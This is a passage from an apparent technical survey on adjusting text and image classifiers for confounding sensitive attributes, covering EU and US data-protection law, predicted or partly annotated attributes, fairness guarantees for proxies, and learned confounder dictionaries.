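Annotators are a reasonable source of perceived race if they see roughly what the decision-maker saw, but a poor one if they work from the text that the classifier will use. When an annotator guesses someone's gender from their tweets, the tweets influence the label, and the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for anything influenced by the cause, which here is the tweets. Using a name or profile picture instead avoids this particular problem.

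High agreement among annotators shows that they perceive people in the same way, but the people themselves might answer differently. The only way to find out is to ask some of them. A random sample of 500 is enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, provided that nearly everyone replies.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some sensitive attributes much more than others. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer who records them needs an ordinary legal basis but no exception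 to Article 9. The tweet example would therefore be much easier to carry out lawfully with gender than with ethnicity.

The prohibition covers data "revealing" an attribute, so it probably applies to an annotator's guess about someone's ethnicity as well as to the person's own answer.

Article 9 makes an exception when a person gives explicit consent for a specified purpose. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* also lists exceptions for research and statistics, data that a person has manifestly made public, and substantial public interest. The exception for public data might cover an ethnicity that someone states in an open profile, but is unlikely to cover one that an annotator infers from their photographs.

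The EU's AI Act relies on the exception for substantial public interest. Its original provision, Article 10(5), let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. Providers develop a system, while deployers use it. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The provision did not apply to systems outside the high-risk category (*It's complicated*, 2025).

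The law changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a broader Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may now process special-category data too. They may do so only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

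1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
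5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

Backdoor adjustment is quite compatible with the duty to delete sensitive attributes, because the finished classifier needs only its weights and each group's share of the population. But a developer who later wants to retrain the classifier, or check whether the link between attribute and label has shifted, would have to collect the attribute again, with a new justification.

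The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with the 120,000 judgements. Read strictly, it would stop a developer from sending records to an outside company for ethnicity labelling. A lawyer might argue that a contractor acting on the developer's instructions is not another party, but the article does not make this clear.

Article 4a also restricts the purpose of the adjustment. A developer who, like Landeiro and Culotta, only wants accuracy under confounding shift could not rely on it unless the shift was also likely to cause the kinds of harm the article lists. The developer also could not reuse the data for another purpose. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) says that a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and later uses them for marketing would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. The paper discusses the original provision,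 but Article 4a keeps the same safeguards.

The permission in Article 4a takes effect before the corresponding duties. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most stand-alone high-risk systems must comply with the Act's requirements from 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. These requirements include looking for bias in the data. Article 4a does not require anyone added by the July amendment to look for bias.

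Further changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation in December 2026. On 21 October, the member states agreed on a position that would allow training AI models on sensitive data, subject to new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Parliament has not agreed on its own position, but Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects it to do so in February. Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 9 applies as it stands.

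### What American lenders may ask

In the United States, whether a lender may ask about sensitive attributes depends on the product. As Regulation B stood in August 2026, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* barred lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with limited exceptions. A bank must ask for the race of someone applying for a mortgage on their main home, but generally may not ask the same person when they apply for a credit card.

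Other exceptions cover certain small-business loans, for which many lenders must collect the principal owners' ethnicity, race and sex, and special credit programmes, where lenders need such information to decide who is eligible. A lender may also ask for this information to run a "self-test" of its own compliance. It must then tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer.

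Being allowed to collect an attribute does not mean being allowed to train a model on it. A separate part of Regulation B governs how lenders may use information, and the notice to mortgage applicants gives monitoring as the reason for asking. A lender could argue that nobody has treated the applicant differently, because an adjusted prediction does not depend on the applicant's recorded race. But the lender would need legal advice before relying on that argument, because race was still used in training to set the model's weights.

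### What practitioners have

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) draws on interviews with 38 people who work in or close to algorithmic fairness. They often lacked the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias. Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and use it to assess discrimination. Thirty-eight interviews are too few to estimate how common each situation is.

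*Awareness in Practice* (2019) found the same inconsistency in American employment, credit and health care, where the law requires some companies to collect sensitive attributes and prohibits others from doing so. It warns that methods that depend on these attributes might never be used outside research if the companies that control access to jobs and loans are unable or reluctant to collect or infer them.

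Many organisations know the sensitive attribute for only some people. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that developers know either everyone's attributes or nobody's. They cite a survey in which 14% of teenagers on Facebook had made their full profiles public. A developer with partial data like this could not apply the standard method to the whole dataset, but would still have some attributes to work with.

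### The case for collecting and the case against

The main argument for collecting sensitive attributes is that leaving them out does not prevent bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites earlier research showing that removing or ignoring the attributes is ineffective. Other features can still reveal them, as the words do in the worked example. Without the attributes, the developer cannot measure the confounding or remove it by the standard method. The July regulation reflects this argument when it calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest.

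Annotating sensitive attributes creates a privacy risk for the people in the data, because someone could leak or misuse a list of their ethnicities or illnesses. People with the most reason to fear discrimination may be the least willing to be listed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that if providers decide for themselves what the law allows, some will interpret it inconsistently or in their own favour, weakening data protection.

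In January 2026, when the extension of the AI Act's provision was still a proposal, European data protection authorities supported the Act's practical aims. But they insisted that the changes must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, Mondaq reports. According to National Law Review, they wanted sensitive data to still be processed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The member states then restored the strict-necessity standard in their negotiating position, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, and the final text contains it.

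Because collecting a sensitive attribute must be strictly necessary, experimental results bear on whether it is legally justified. A developer who wants to collect ethnicity for backdoor adjustment in a fine-tuned neural network would have to explain why, given the method's poor results in the DeconDTN toolkit. The case would be stronger for subsampling, which needs the same attribute and did better there.

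*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* raises questions that better security would not resolve, such as who defines the social categories, whether people's consent is meaningful, and whether a private company should infer anyone's demographics at all. It explicitly declines to recommend simply lowering the barriers to collecting demographic data.

### Keeping the attribute away from the developer

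A developer does not always need to see each person's sensitive attribute. In the worked example, the adjusted rates depend on eight counts, one for each combination of gender, word and label. Suppose a trusted third party, such as a statistics office, knows everyone's gender. The developer sends it a coded identifier for each person, along with whether that person uses the word and has the label. The third party returns the eight counts: 280 men who use the word and have the label, 120 men who use the word but do not have the label, and so on. The developer can then calculate the adjusted rates of 0.50 and 0.40 without seeing any individual's gender. With thousands of words, there are too many combinations to count, so the third party would have to train the classifier itself and return the weights.

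Secure computation removes the need for one organisation to hold the whole list. In a simple version, software splits each person's value into two numbers and stores them on separate servers. For a man, recorded as 1, one server might hold 5,813 and the other −5,812. Each server adds up its own numbers, and adding the two totals gives the number of men. Real systems choose the numbers so that neither reveals anything alone. Addition is fast, but training a classifier also involves multiplication, which takes much longer because the servers have to exchange messages. The protection fails if the servers' operators share the individual numbers with each other.

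Totals can still expose individuals. The developer knows the words and labels, so if only one person has a particular combination of them, a count by gender reveals that person's gender. The third party can withhold small counts or add random noise to every count. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 hardly affects the count of 280 labelled men who use the word, but it makes a count of 1 meaningless. Both methods therefore lose the most information in the rare strata, where the developer already had too little.

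European law encourages these schemes but may also restrict them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital of the AI Act that favours technology that brings algorithms to the data, so that nobody has to copy or transmit the raw records. Yet Article 4a forbids other parties to receive or access the special-category data, so a developer who already holds ethnicity data could find it hard to pass them to a trusted third party. It would be easier if the third party had collected the data itself, on its own legal basis, and released only totals or a trained model. Article 4a leaves open whether a server has "accessed" the data if it holds only half of each value, which is meaningless on its own.

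## Can a predicted attribute replace an annotated one?

A developer who cannot afford to annotate a sensitive attribute for everyone can annotate it for some people and predict the rest. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Train an attribute classifier on a small labelled set, for example to predict gender from tweets.
2. Use it to fill in the attribute for everyone else.
3. Run backdoor adjustment as if the predictions were annotations.

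Predicting the attribute saves most of the annotation, but adjusting for the prediction removes much less confounding than the classifier's accuracy suggests. In the worked example, getting 80% of the genders right still leaves about three-quarters of the confounding.

### How much confounding remains

Take the 1,000 people in the worked example and list the wrong gender for a random 20% of the men and 20% of the women. This assumes that the errors are independent of the word and the label once gender is fixed: a man who uses the word is as likely to appear as a woman in the data as a man who does not. The counts become:

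| Listed gender | Word | People | With the label | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | present | 340 | 230 | 0.676 |
| Man | absent | 160 | 64 | 0.400 |
| Woman | present | 160 | 80 | 0.500 |
| Woman | absent | 340 | 76 | 0.224 |

The 340 people in the first row are 80% of the 400 men who use the word and 20% of the 100 women who do. Half of the population are still predicted to be men, so the adjusted rates are (0.676 + 0.500)/2 = 0.588 with the word and (0.400 + 0.224)/2 = 0.312 without it. The adjusted difference is therefore 0.276, compared with a true difference of 0.10 and an unadjusted one of 0.34. Adjustment removes only 0.064 of the 0.24 that gender contributed, leaving about 74% of the confounding.

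Each listed group contains both men and women, in proportions that differ between people who use the word and people who do not. Among the people listed as men, 94% of those who use the word are actually men (320 of 340), compared with only 50% of those who do not (80 of 160). Being a man adds 0.4 to the label rate, so this 0.44 difference in the share of men produces the excess of 0.176 (0.44 × 0.4).

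| Error rate in gender | Adjusted difference | Confounding that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.164 | 27% |
| 10% | 0.212 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.276 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.314 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.340 | 100% |

The share of confounding that remains rises fastest when the error rate is low. It depends only slightly on how strongly gender influences use of the word. For example, if 60% of men and 40% of women used the word, an error rate of 20% would still leave 65% of the confounding.

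Errors in a measured variable can weaken its estimated association with another variable, which statisticians call attenuation bias. Among people who use the word, the label rate is 0.40 higher for men than for women, but only 0.18 higher for people listed as men than for people listed as women. A classifier trained on these data gives the group features too little weight and leaves the rest of the gender difference in the weights of the words.

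Landeiro and Culotta showed in 2017 that errors in the attribute weaken backdoor adjustment, by deliberately entering wrong genders in their tweet data. They trained on data with a strong link between gender and city, then tested where the link was weak. With the correct genders, backdoor adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85, and the gain shrank quickly as they added errors. The standard deviation of F1 across different shifts also rose, from 0.028 with no errors to 0.052 with 10% errors and 0.062 with 20%.

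### When the attribute classifier reads the same text

Assuming that errors are random is optimistic, because attribute classifiers make mistakes about particular kinds of people. In the worked example, the best way to guess gender from the word is to label everyone who uses it a man and everyone else a woman. This is right for 80% of people, the same accuracy as before. But now everyone labeled a man uses the word and nobody labeled a woman does, so positivity fails and neither group has both users and non-users of the word to compare.

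With thousands of words the failure is less obvious, but it still occurs because the predicted gender depends only on the text and so gives the main classifier no information beyond it. Adding the prediction can still change the result through the penalty on weights, but the adjustment formula does not guarantee any benefit. The prediction is also an effect of the text, like an annotator's guess from someone's tweets, so a first name is again a safer source.

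### Correcting for known errors

If the errors are random, a developer who knows how common they are can use algebra to recover the true counts. In the first table, 230 people listed as men and 80 listed as women use the word and have the label. If the true numbers of men and women in this group are m and w, then 0.8m + 0.2w = 230 and 0.2m + 0.8w = 80, which gives m = 280 and w = 30, the original counts.

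Kuroki and Pearl (2014) extended backdoor adjustment to confounders measured with error, but Landeiro and Culotta note that their method does not scale to inputs with many features. The equations above have the same limitation because nearly every text is unique. For a text that occurs once and whose author is classified as a man, the equations give counts of 1.33 men and −0.33 women.

Landeiro and Culotta therefore tried two other corrections. Both start from an attribute classifier trained on a separate dataset and leave the adjustment unchanged.

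Thresholding discards everyone whose gender is predicted with confidence below some value ε. This removes many of the wrong predictions, but at ε = 0.9 it left only about half of the training examples. It also keeps people who write in ways typical of their predicted gender, so the classifier is trained on even fewer men who write like women, the examples it needs to separate gender from vocabulary.

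**Correlation matching** keeps everyone. It estimates how strongly the true attribute correlates with the label, then changes some of the predicted attributes until they show that correlation. If r′ is the correlation between the label and the predictions, the estimate is

r̂ = r′ × √(1 + V_e / V_z)

V_e is the variance of the errors, where each prediction counts as 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Cross-validation on the attribute classifier's own labelled data provides this variance. V_z is the variance of the attribute, which they estimate by subtracting V_e from the variance of the predictions.

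For a balanced yes-or-no attribute with the same error rate e in both groups, the formula becomes very simple. The variance of the errors is e(1 − e) and the variance of the predictions is 1/4, so V_z comes out as 1/4 − e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²/4. Then

1 + V_e / V_z = (1/4) / V_z = 1/(1 − 2e)²

and r̂ = r′/(1 − 2e). With 20% errors, the method multiplies the observed correlation by 1.67. This is exactly right for random errors, since they shrink the correlation by a factor of 1 − 2e.

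The formula is inaccurate when one group has more errors than the other. Suppose a classifier mistakes 40% of men for women but never mistakes women for men. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the formula multiplies the correlation by 2.05 when it should multiply it by 1.53. The formula is also inaccurate when the words that reveal gender predict the label for other reasons. If the developer guesses gender from the single word in the worked example, the estimate is 0.57, but the true correlation is 0.46.

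### Which predictions to change

With n people there are 2ⁿ ways to assign a yes-or-no attribute, too many to search. Landeiro and Culotta want an assignment that the attribute classifier considers probable and whose correlation with the label is close to r̂. They approach it greedily:

1. Give everyone the most probable attribute.
2. Go through the people in order of confidence.
3. Flip a person's attribute if that brings the correlation closer to r̂, and otherwise leave it alone.
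4. Stop when the correlation no longer gets closer.

For example, if the correlation is too low in data where New Yorkers are mostly men, flipping a New Yorker's label from woman to man raises it. The paper describes the order of the flips as descending confidence, but its stated aim is to flip the likely mistakes first, which means starting with the least confident predictions.

On the tweets, the corrected correlation was within 0.1 of the true one, while the uncorrected one was off by as much as 0.4. Thresholding had to discard 60% of the examples to give an equally good estimate. The gender predictions also improved, with their F1 score rising from 0.77 to 0.90 when the true correlation was 0.8. But at that correlation in balanced data, guessing from the city alone would get 90% of the genders right, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks.

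Getting the correlation right does not by itself remove confounding. Suppose a developer ignored the texts and drew each person's gender at random, using the true share of men among people with the same label. The correlation would be correct on average, but the drawn gender would be related to the words only through the label, so the words would keep the weights that confounding had given them. Correlation matching therefore relies on the attribute classifier to identify which people's predicted gender should be flipped.

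### How good the attribute classifier must be

Landeiro and Culotta's best gender classifier had an F1 score of 0.784. When they used its predictions without correction, backdoor adjustment did about as well as ordinary logistic regression. Thresholding added a few points at most. Correlation matching raised the F1 score for predicting the city by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, close to the result with recorded genders.

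They then made the gender classifier worse by adding errors to its training data. The next table shows the standard deviation of the main classifier's F1 score across shifts, where a lower value means more robust. The second column is the factor 1/(1 − 2e), taking the error rate e as one minus the gender classifier's F1 score, which is roughly right for a balanced attribute.

| F1 of the gender classifier | Correction factor | No correction | Thresholding | Correlation matching |
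|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 1.8 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.764 | 1.9 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| 0.702 | 2.5 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.670 | 2.9 | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| 0.645 | 3.4 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 8.8 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 0.519 | 26 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.092 |

Correlation matching cut the spread by two-thirds with the best gender classifier. Landeiro and Culotta recommend it only when the classifier's F1 score is above about 0.65, and say that thresholding cannot adjust for the confounder when the score is below 0.75. Matching may fail with weaker classifiers because it multiplies the observed correlation by a large correction factor, almost nine at an F1 score of 0.557, so a small mistake in the error rate or in the observed correlation becomes a large one.

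A second experiment, predicting whether 4,084 Twitter users smoked, gave less favourable results. Gender was again the confounder, and the gender classifier was of similar quality (F1 0.791). Correlation matching came close to adjustment with recorded gender over most of the range, but lost accuracy at one extreme. When no shift occurred, both methods were about five points worse than the alternatives.

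### Using the annotations that exist

A developer with annotations for a random sample can also run backdoor adjustment on that sample alone. Suppose there are 10,000 people like those in the worked example and 1,000 have a recorded gender. For one word, adjusting on the 1,000 is clearly better than adjusting on predicted genders for all 10,000. The small sample gives an estimate centred on the true difference of 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.04. Predicted genders with 20% random errors give an estimate that varies very little but is centred on 0.276.

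Discarding 90% of the data does much more harm when the model is a large neural network. In *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) trained networks to estimate a person's age group from a photograph, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. When only 10% of the photographs had an ethnicity label, a leading fairness method trained on that 10% was both less fair and less accurate than ordinary training on all the photographs. Predicting the missing labels with an ethnicity classifier worked better, but the classifier's errors still reduced fairness considerably.

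Jung and colleagues' own method, Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL), uses the predicted attribute as a pseudo-label only when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is the one that best separates right predictions from wrong ones on part of the annotated data. Below it, CGL draws a random label from the distribution of the attribute among people with the same target label. Jung and colleagues prove that, for their fairness measure, a random label has the same effect as exempting that person from the fairness constraint. With 10% of the ethnicity labels, combining CGL with a fairness method called MFD raised accuracy by 8.2 points and reduced the fairness gap by 8.8 points compared with running MFD on the annotated photographs alone.

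They also added 73,377 photographs from another collection, without using their ethnicity labels:

| Training | Accuracy | Largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 80.3% | 39.0 |
| MFD, original photographs | 83.5% | 25.0 |
| Ordinary, with the extra photographs | 81.2% | 24.0 |
| MFD and CGL, with the extra photographs | 84.4% | 19.5 |

Using more photographs improved fairness about as much as the fairness method did. The new collection was ethnically balanced, which may explain part of the improvement.

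CGL's random labels are harmless in a fairness constraint but would be a poor choice for backdoor adjustment because, like the random genders described above, they have the right correlation but don't change the weights of the words. A developer who wants to adjust should leave people whose predicted attribute is uncertain out of the fit, or give them less weight, and accept the selection this causes.

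*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) states that CGL is sensitive to the choice of threshold, and describes alternatives. PLEA gives people less weight the more likely their pseudo-label is to be wrong. FairLISA trains on people with known and unknown attributes together. According to *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024), FairLISA has a filter that removes information about the attribute from each user's representation, and a discriminator that tries to detect what is left. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) applies fairness constraints only to people whose attribute the classifier predicts with low uncertainty. It reports that filling in missing attributes can still produce a reasonably fair model, but with a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the true attributes allow.

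Another option is to leave missing attributes blank. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a fairness method on photographs of celebrities, using people without a recorded attribute only to learn the main task. Ordinary training left a demographic-parity gap of 52.8 points. The method reduced the gap to 21.8 points with 10% of the attributes missing, 28.0 with 30%, 36.7 with 50%, and 46.5 with 70%, by which point most of the benefit was gone. As the gap widened, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 84.4%, almost matching the 84.5% of ordinary training.

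### Inferred attributes in other fairness methods

Research on inferred attributes has since moved from backdoor adjustment to fairness methods in general. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) compares six such methods. Its simulations flipped the sensitive attribute at rates from 0% to 100% in the COMPAS data and a dataset of credit-card customers. Fairness improved as the attribute became more accurate, and whether the errors fell equally on both groups or mostly on one made little difference.

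The same study also used real gender classifiers. The task was to predict the party of 736 American politicians from their tweets, and the measure of fairness was the ratio between the two genders' rates of positive predictions. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.8 as non-discriminatory. Without any fairness method the ratio was 0.52. The table uses a gender classifier with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of about 76%:

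| Method | Ratio with recorded gender | Ratio with inferred gender | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.899 | 0.693 | 46% |
| Reweighting | 0.908 | 0.718 | 51% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.843 | 0.672 | 47% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.862 | 0.681 | 47% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.894 | 0.733 | 57% |
| Threshold optimizer | 0.939 | 0.713 | 46% |

The study recommends using an inferred attribute when its accuracy is at least 75%, because every fairness method then did better than using none. Its results support a weaker conclusion. At about that accuracy, roughly half of the improvement remained on the politicians' data, and the scores of all six methods fell from above 0.8 to below it. The dataset has too few politicians for small differences between the methods to mean much.

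In *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, Shah, Shen and colleagues found that enforcing fairness on uncertain sensitive attributes can achieve much less fairness than enforcing it on attributes known with certainty. To close this gap, they propose an algorithm based on the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data.

### What fairness for a proxy guarantees

A predicted attribute is a proxy, a measured variable that carries information about one that is not recorded. A predictor that treats the predicted groups equally does not necessarily treat the real groups equally, or even nearly so. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example.

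Two groups, + and −, are equally common, and each person has one feature x between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome to predict. In group +, 80% of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 20% between 0.75 and 1. In group −, 60% are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. The best guess from x is that everyone with x up to 0.5 belongs to group + and everyone else to group −, which is right for 90% of people.

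To equalise the predicted groups with as little error as possible, the predictor adds 0.3 to every x up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every larger x. Predictions for both predicted groups are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so there is no gap when groups are defined by the proxy. But 40% of the real group + and 60% of the real group − get a prediction below the midpoint of 0.55. Before the correction, 80% of the real group + and 20% of the real group − were below the median. The correction therefore shrank the real gap from 60 points to 20 and reversed its direction.

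Guessing each person's group discards the classifier's uncertainty. A third of people between 0.75 and 1 belong to group +, but the guess puts all of them in group −. For demographic parity, a developer can measure the gap more accurately by using probabilities instead of guesses. In the worked example, the adjusted scores are 0.50 with the word and 0.40 without it. If the developer counts everyone who uses the word as a man and everyone else as a woman, the gap between men and women appears to be 0.10. If each person who uses the word counts as 0.8 of a man and 0.2 of a woman, and the reverse for everyone else, the averages are 0.48 and 0.42, and the gap is 0.06, which is correct. This method works whenever the score depends only on features that the attribute classifier also takes as input, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate for the population in question.

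*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that using predicted race shrinks estimated disparities toward the majority group, even when the predictions are highly accurate overall. It recommends treating such audits as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

### Why adjustment needs some people with both labels

Accurate probabilities are not enough for backdoor adjustment. Suppose that in one dataset 62% of people who use the word have the label, and in a separate one 80% of people who use it are men. Neither dataset shows what share of the men or of the women have the label. If none of the women had it, 77.5% of the men would, and the adjusted rate would be 0.39. If all of the women had it, 52.5% of the men would, and the adjusted rate would be 0.76. For people who do not use the word, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from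 0.175 to 0.55. The two datasets are therefore compatible with any adjusted difference from −0.16 to 0.59.

Equalized odds raises the same difficulty, because it also involves the attribute and the label together. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, discuss two conditions under which a proxy would suffice:

- Kallus and colleagues showed that separate datasets identify the gap if the label and the prediction are independent of the attribute once the features are known. For backdoor adjustment this is no help, because gender would then make no difference to the label given the text, and there would be no confounding to remove.
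- Awasthi and colleagues showed that the true gap is proportional to the gap between predicted groups if the prediction is independent of the predicted attribute, given the true attribute and the label. Reducing one then reduces the other. Two classifiers that read the same text will rarely satisfy this, and nobody can check it without data on the true attribute and the label together.

Bharti and colleagues avoid these assumptions by calculating the worst case. Their bound on the gap in true-positive rates uses the size of each predicted group among people with the label, its true-positive rate, and how often the attribute classifier makes each kind of error. When both kinds of error are equally common, each affecting a share u of the population, the bound is

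|t₁ − t₀| + u(1/s₁ + 1/s₀)

where t₁ and t₀ are the true-positive rates of the two predicted groups, and s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the population who have the label and belong to each predicted group.

Suppose half of the population has the label, split equally between the predicted groups, so that s₁ and s₀ are both 0.25. If the attribute classifier is wrong for 2% of people, u is 0.01, and a predictor with no measured gap could still have a true gap of 8 points. If the classifier is wrong for 20%, the true gap could be 80 points, so the bound is informative only when the attribute is very easy to predict.

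Sex predicted from chest X-rays meets that requirement. On the CheXpert dataset, a classifier predicted patients' sex with an error rate of 2.3%, and Bharti and colleagues used its predictions to correct another classifier that detects abnormal X-rays. They could then certify that true-positive rates for men and women differed by no more than about 6 percentage points, down from 10 before the correction.

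They also prove that equalising the predicted groups gives the best guarantee only if both kinds of error are equally common. In a simulation with an error rate of only 4%, but with all the errors in one direction, equalising the predicted groups led to a larger worst-case gap in false-positive rates than making no correction. Their method minimises the worst-case gap, so another correction can sometimes produce a smaller true gap. The simpler correction did so on the X-rays, though a developer without records of patients' sex could not have known that.

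Sometimes the proxy itself is the right variable to adjust for. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of toxicity classifiers, for which dialect may matter more than demographic group. If dialect links the text to the label, a developer can adjust for it directly without inferring anyone's race, though a legal audit might still require race.

### When people withhold the attribute for a reason

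Partly annotated data are easiest to use when the gaps are random. When people choose whether to disclose an attribute, the error in the adjusted estimate depends on what influences their choice. The next table shows the worked example under several disclosure patterns, with the adjustment using only the people who disclose their gender. Every row except the second uses the true population shares as weights.

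| Who withholds their gender | Adjusted rate with the word | Adjusted rate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 40% of women and 10% of men, weights taken from those who disclose | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Half of the women with the label | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Half of the women with the label who use the word | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

If disclosure depends only on gender, only the weights need correcting. If it also depends on the label, for instance because women with an illness are more reluctant to answer, the rates themselves are wrong. Even then, a logistic regression would give the word the right weight, because withholding removes the same share of labelled women whether or not they use the word. The last pattern is the worst because it also distorts the word's weight.

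Predicting the missing genders does not solve this. The attribute classifier is trained on people who disclosed, among whom women are underrepresented, so it will tend to misclassify women as men more often than the reverse. These unequal errors undermine both correlation matching and the simple correction for equalized odds. Cross-validation will not reveal the imbalance, since it tests the classifier only on people who disclosed.

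In *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested their method, FDVAE, on data with unequal gaps. FDVAE is a neural network that separates the information in a person's features into a part related to the sensitive attribute and an unrelated part, and infers missing attributes from the related part alone. It then penalises differences between groups, weighting each person by their inferred probability of belonging to each group. The network could reduce this penalty by changing which group it infers people belong to, so Wang and colleagues prevent the penalty from influencing the inferred attributes.

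They hid the attribute for 20% of the favoured group and 10% of the other group, and in a harder test, for 40% and 20%. FDVAE had a smaller demographic-parity gap than six other methods on all three datasets. On Adult, for example, its gap was 0.068, and the next best was 0.084. However, those six methods use no attributes, while FDVAE had the real attribute for most people.

It inferred the hidden attributes poorly, getting between 62% and 70% of them right. Members of the favoured group were twice as likely to have their attribute hidden, so always guessing that group would be right 67% of the time if the groups were equally large, and about 80% of the time on Adult, where roughly two-thirds of the people are men. The improvement in fairness therefore probably came more from the recorded attributes than from the inferred ones. The test also used the mildest pattern of withholding, in which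 disclosure depended on the group but not on the outcome.

A developer cannot tell which pattern applies from the incomplete data alone. The most direct check is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not answer and persuade as many as possible to do so, for example by having a trusted third party ask. Even a few hundred replies would show whether the attribute classifier is accurate for them and whether their labels differ from those of people who answered the first time.

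## Can an unrecorded confounder be learned from the data?

The methods in the previous section need the real sensitive attribute for at least some people. Other methods use no attribute labels. They construct a confounder from the data and adjust for it, which often improves accuracy. But researchers cannot confirm from the data alone that a constructed confounder is the right one, and the most popular kind does not meet the backdoor criterion.

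### A dictionary of clusters

A confounder dictionary is a list of typical contexts that a clustering algorithm finds in the training data, and each cluster serves as a stratum. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses one to recognise people's emotions in photographs. Systems for this task use the background as well as the person, because faces are often blurred or hidden. In the EMOTIC dataset, most training photographs with a lot of greenery have positive labels. A system can therefore learn to treat trees as evidence of happiness and misclassify an unhappy person in a park.

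Nobody has labelled the contexts, so Yang and colleagues construct them:

1. Black out the person in each training photograph.
2. Put what remains through a network trained on Places365, a collection of labelled scenes. This turns each background into 2,048 numbers.
3. Group similar backgrounds with the k-means algorithm, into 256 clusters for EMOTIC.
4. Represent each cluster by the average of its members, zᵢ, and set P(zᵢ) to the cluster's share of the training photographs.
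5. For each photograph, compute Σᵢ λᵢ zᵢ P(zᵢ) and give it to the classifier together with the usual features. The attention weight λᵢ depends on how well the photograph matches cluster i.

The last step is a version of the average-confounder shortcut, so the classifier needs only one pass.

Yang and colleagues added this module to five existing systems. On EMOTIC, it raised mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks photographs that show an emotion above those that do not, by 2.7 to 3.9 points. The gains were 2.3 to 3.7 points on GroupWalk, which contains street videos, and 1.3 to 2.5 points of accuracy on CAER-S, which contains stills from television shows. The gains were very uneven across emotions. On EMOTIC, anticipation is one of 26 categories but accounts for between a third and a half of the average gain.

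The next table shows what happened on EMOTIC when they changed parts of the module in the oldest and the strongest of the five systems:

| Version | EMOT-Net | EmotiCon |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 27.93 | 35.28 |
| Full module | 30.88 | 39.13 |
| Random vectors instead of cluster centres | 26.56 | 35.12 |
| Person not blacked out | 29.86 | 38.06 |
| Without P(zᵢ) | 30.63 | 39.05 |
| Without λᵢ | 30.05 | 38.53 |

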